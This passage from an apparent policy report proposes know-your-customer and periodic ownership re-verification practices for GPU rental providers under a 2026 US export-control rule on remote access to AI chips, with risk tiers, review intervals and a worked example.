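| Risk tiers | With changes | Providers know rented capacity exactly, but ownership matters at every size | Moderate: Nationwide shows the harm of missing tiers, not where to put the cut-offs |
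| Baseline of expected activity | With changes | Works for the size of a rental, poorly for its purpose | Moderate: forecasts exposed several bad customers, in cases that regulators selected |
| Triggers from the firm's own records | With changes | Chip counts show growth but not a sale of shares | Moderate for payments, but no published catch rate |
| Outside data on owners | Yes | Same sources, same gaps | Weak: plausible, but without measured results |
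| Maximum review interval | Not as a yearly date; yes with a shorter limit | Many rentals end before the date arrives | Sound arithmetic, no trial |
| Deadlines for decisions | With changes | Providers need hours or days | Fairly weak: banks that had deadlines still missed them |
| Tests that data feeds are complete | Yes | A provider can count its chips | Strong: a simple comparison exposed Metro Bank's missing accounts |

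### Tiers by rented capacity

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold of 10^26 operations, the total computing used to train a very large model. The provider would cut off access at 100% if it hadn't finished its KYC checks by then.

The 2026 rule counts capacity at one moment, so a provider can't copy the measure of total operations. A training run of 10^26 operations in 60 days needs an estimated 48,000 H100s. At the same rate, 758 H100s, enough to exceed the 2026 threshold, would take more than ten years to reach that total, and the first warning, at 50%, would come after about five. The 50% and 80% warnings still work if the provider applies them to capacity, which puts them at 379 and 607 H100s.

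A provider could then use three tiers:

- low: fewer than 76 H100s, which is under 10% of the threshold;
- medium: 76 to 378;
- high: 379 or more, plus every covered company and every reseller, whatever its size.

These cut-offs are judgements, like a bank's points. The tier should determine how often and how thoroughly the provider checks, but every customer should have to name its owners and ultimate parent at signup. If BIS counts covered customers' GPUs together, eleven such customers renting 70 H100s each would exceed the threshold, and a provider that asked only its large customers about ownership would not know.

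Capacity is also a poor measure of danger. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a small model can match larger ones if it uses more computing each time it answers. A provider therefore shouldn't lower a customer's tier just because the customer has switched from training models to running them.

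### A baseline of declared use

Where a bank asks a customer what payments to expect, a GPU provider would ask how many chips the customer expects to rent, for how long, for what kind of work and for whom. The number of chips is the most useful answer because the provider can check it exactly.

Who a customer is working for matters more than what it uses the GPUs for, since BIS's remote-access rule also covers customers that train models for covered companies. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) treats who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits as separate questions. BIS had already said in May 2025 that training models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule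 And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, also propose that providers investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets its capacity.

A provider can compare the kind of work a customer declared with the customer's network traffic. Heim and Egan explain that a model in public use, unlike a training run, sends a steady stream of data to many internet addresses and is often quieter at night. If a customer said it would run a chatbot but the chips it rents send almost nothing out for weeks, the provider should ask why.

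Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, because a front company can claim a suitable business. They rate thorough KYC checks and audits of computing use as medium. These ratings are judgements that haven't been tested, but the low one seems right. The declaration is still worth collecting because it is easy to collect, and the contract can let the provider end the rental if the declaration is false.

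### Triggers and outside data

Egan and Heim propose two triggers from the provider's own records: an order larger than the stated project needs, and use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A provider can check for the first before it switches the chips on, so it is better placed there than a bank monitoring payments.

The check needs to happen when the customer places an order, because capacity grows in jumps. A customer that goes from 500 H100s to 800 in a single order passes the 80% and 100% marks together, and an alert based on the previous night's usage would arrive too late. Checking the order shouldn't be very disruptive. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, so the provider would probably already be talking to a customer who reached the 80% mark of 607 H100s.

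A provider needs the same outside sources as a bank to notice a change of owner. It should also screen customers against the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. When in force, BIS's Affiliates Rule applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, even if it isn't listed itself. BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, so providers should check whether it applies again before they set up their screening (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

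Avellar and Grunewald say that KYC checks work as a screen before a chip is exported but can't serve as ongoing monitoring. That is fair for a chip seller, which may never hear from the buyer again, but a GPU rental provider has a continuing relationship with its customer and can repeat the check. Its contract can also require the customer to give notice before a change of control. Dishonest customers will ignore the clause, but it gives the provider a clear right to cut them off when it discovers the breach.

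### Review dates for short rentals

Suppose a provider reviews every customer on the same date each year, and a customer is equally likely to start a 30-day rental on any day. The chance that the rental includes the review date is

30 ÷ 365 = 8%.

Shorter intervals help, but not enough for the shortest rentals.

| Length of rental | Yearly review | Review every 90 days | Review every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
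| 7 days | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 30 days | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| 90 days | 25% | 100% | 100% |

If an annual review is timed from signup, as it usually is in a bank, it will never fall within a 30-day rental. The customer will have been gone for eleven months when the review is due.

A check at each new order suits short rentals better. But FinCEN ended the equivalent rule for US banks in February 2026, and the banks' complaint about repeated checks on the same day would apply to GPU rental too. To avoid this, the provider could accept an ownership confirmation for, say, 30 days and ask for a new one at the first order after that.

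The provider still needs a maximum interval between checks for customers that stay. Reasonable starting points might be 90 days for the high tier, 180 days for the medium tier and a year for the low tier. The interval should run from the last time the customer confirmed its owners. Renewing a contract shouldn't restart it, because then a customer whose monthly rental renews automatically could go for years without a check.

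With a limit of 90 days between confirmations, the next confirmation comes an average of 45 days after a change of owner, but it reveals the change only if the customer tells the truth.

### Deadlines when nobody can undo the harm

When HMRC spotted the furlough fraud at Nationwide, it got most of the money frozen. A GPU provider can't do anything similar once a customer has trained a model and copied it elsewhere. A customer could also complete three 30-day rentals within Barclays' 90-day deadline for reviews. A provider should therefore limit the customer's capacity first and investigate afterwards. The banks in the enforcement cases usually did the opposite.

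A GPU rental provider can restrict a customer's access gently, one chip at a time. It might refuse only the extra chips a customer has requested, keep the existing ones running, and cut off all access only when a smaller limit would not be enough.

The provider's software can also enforce the deadline. At Santander, an account stayed open when nobody acted on a decision to close it. A provider could set its system so that an unapproved increase lapses automatically. Commerzbank London had an automatic block, but managers switched it off when too many reviews were overdue. Someone outside the sales team, perhaps the finance director in a small company, should therefore have to approve any override and should see a weekly list of them.

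### Counting the chips

A provider knows how many chips it owns, so it can use that total to look for customers it hasn't checked, whereas a bank has no independent total to confirm that it is monitoring every payment. If a provider has 4,000 H100s, with 3,500 assigned to customers who have an ownership check on file and 300 idle, then 200 are unaccounted for. The customers using them may have signed up through a system that doesn't send their details to the one that checks owners, much as Metro's new accounts never reached its monitoring software.

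Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar test for usage, in which the provider adds up the computing for each customer and compares the sum with the total hours it billed. A provider could also create a dummy customer with a parent company in Shenzhen, order 607 chips for it, and check whether the ownership and capacity alerts both appear.

Resellers can defeat the chip count, because the chips look accounted for while people the provider hasn't identified use them. A cautious provider would count a reseller's whole allocation as rented to covered companies until the reseller identifies its users.

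Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to covered companies from the rest. This could make the running total easier to keep, but a customer that changes owners might then have to move.

### Reporting a suspicion, and what other providers know

A bank that suspects a customer can file a SAR, and US law protects it from being sued for doing so. GPU rental providers have no such system. They, or the companies that ship chips to them, do have to file certain things with BIS:

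- an application for a licence, which BIS considers case by case;
- a report to use the exception for commercial recommender systems;
- monthly reports on chips shipped without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which National Law Review says must name the parties' ultimate parents.

BIS also wants companies to report their own past breaches. None of these is designed for a provider that only suspects a customer. The provider could still write to BIS, but the lawyers' accounts of the rule describe no standard form, deadline or legal protection for such a report. Before the need arises, a provider should take legal advice and add a contract clause letting it share ownership and usage records with the authorities.

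Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run an online platform where cloud providers would report each customer's computing use twice a year. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Their account of US banking suggests that a reporting duty achieves little without enforcement. Regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

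A provider also can't see what its customers rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim would require providers to share information about customers close to the threshold, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Avellar and Grunewald suggest section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, under which US financial institutions share information, as a model. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, although Egan and Heim are somewhat hopeful because US regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats.

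Providers have little commercial reason to start sharing customer information, since a customer that splits its rental between two unconnected providers probably doesn't put either in breach. Matching names would also miss a customer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless both providers had correctly identified the shells' shared parent company.

### A worked example

Suppose that Alder Bay, the AI start-up renting in Malaysia, had begun with 500 H100s instead of 800. Those chips total about 7.9 million TPP, or 66% of the threshold, which puts the company in the high tier from the first day. Its owners, Ruiz and Cole, say they will train models for their own products and don't expect to need more chips for a year.

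In month 6, Alder Bay asks for 700 chips. In month 8, Ruiz sells her 60% stake to the company headquartered in Shenzhen, and Alder Bay keeps using the chips exactly as before. The deadlines here are suggestions.

| | Growth, month 6 | Change of owner, month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the alert | The order, because it passes 607 chips | A registry, the news or a notice from the customer; chips, bills and logins stay the same |
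| First action | Hold the extra chips and keep the 500 running | Allow no more growth and add Alder Bay to the running total for covered companies |
| Deadline for it | Before any new chip goes live | The same working day |
| What to find out | Current owners, the reason for the growth, and who will get the models | Where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered and when the sale took effect |
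| Decision | Approve, approve in part or refuse, within five working days | Keep with a cap, apply for a licence or end the rental, within ten working days |
| If the customer doesn't answer | It stays at 500 | The provider treats it as covered and gives notice to end the rental |

The growth is harmless because Alder Bay isn't a covered company in month 6, so it could rent thousands of chips without affecting the threshold. The 80% alert is useful because it makes the provider confirm the owners when the customer wants something and has a reason to reply.

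The sale is more serious, and no capacity alert will detect it. After the sale, covered companies have access to at least 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP. The provider doesn't need a licence if BIS counts each customer separately, but if BIS pools them, it can rent only 57 more H100s to all other covered companies combined. If it already rents 100 to another covered customer, the total would be 800, and it would have to withdraw 43 from those two customers to get back below the threshold.

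It would have to do that immediately rather than wait ten days for the final decision. The rule's 90-day transition for existing rentals wouldn't help if the sale came after the rule.

If no outside source reports the sale, the provider has to rely on the maximum review interval. Alder Bay confirmed its owners in month 6, so with a 90-day limit the provider will ask again in month 9, about a month after the sale. With a yearly limit, it wouldn't ask until month 18. If Ruiz lies in month 9, the provider may still not find out about the sale.

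### Cost, privacy and displacement

Small providers may object that they can't afford a compliance department. Heim and Egan answered this in 2023 by saying that very few customers would come near their threshold, and those that did would be rich companies. That answer is much weaker now, because their threshold implied a cluster of about 48,000 H100s, while about 760 are enough to exceed the 2026 threshold. A fairly ordinary start-up might want several hundred.

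Re-verification can take little work if its frequency depends on the customer's tier. A provider with five high-tier customers, 20 medium and 75 low would need about 135 ownership confirmations a year at the intervals suggested above. At half an hour each, these would take less than 70 hours, plus time to follow up alerts. Even at $1 per chip-hour, well below the $5 that Heim and Egan assumed, renting 607 H100s for 30 days costs $437,000. The $2,200 that Fenergo gives as a bank's average cost per review would be 0.5% of that.

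The same review would cost more than a weekend's rental of eight chips, so for small customers the provider should rely on a declaration and automatic screening. A provider whose whole linked network contains fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the threshold. It might satisfy its chip suppliers mostly by proving its size, although it would still have to consider BIS's 50% test for a main user.

Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by arguing that providers already hold usage data for billing and don't need to see a customer's code or data. This is a good answer for chip counts, but it is less convincing for the personal information in their list of possible requirements, which includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of owners and key staff. They also suggest treating senior managers' current links to research institutions in a country of concern as a possible risk factor.

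A provider can avoid much of this. The licence requirement depends on where companies have their headquarters, so an engineer's passport doesn't affect it. The provider could collect company ownership details from every customer, ask for personal documents only where it can't otherwise tell who controls a customer, and delete those documents after a set time. It should do no more than ask a customer about login locations.

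The hardest objection to answer is that if careful providers ask awkward questions, the customers with the most to hide will rent from providers that don't. Chinese demand similarly moved to neighbouring countries after the earlier chip controls. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that if the US acted alone, it could push customers towards places with looser rules.

The 2026 rule reduces this problem because it applies worldwide and works through the chip supply, so sellers may refuse to supply a careless provider. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would make a large undeclared cluster harder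 to hide.

But a provider that already has all the chips it needs has less to fear from sellers, and a covered company turned away in Malaysia could still try to rent in Texas, where the rule doesn't apply. Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks are worthwhile if they make evasion more expensive, even when they can't prevent it. That is a reasonable case for re-verification, but a careful provider will probably lose some business to careless ones unless the government also enforces the rule against them.
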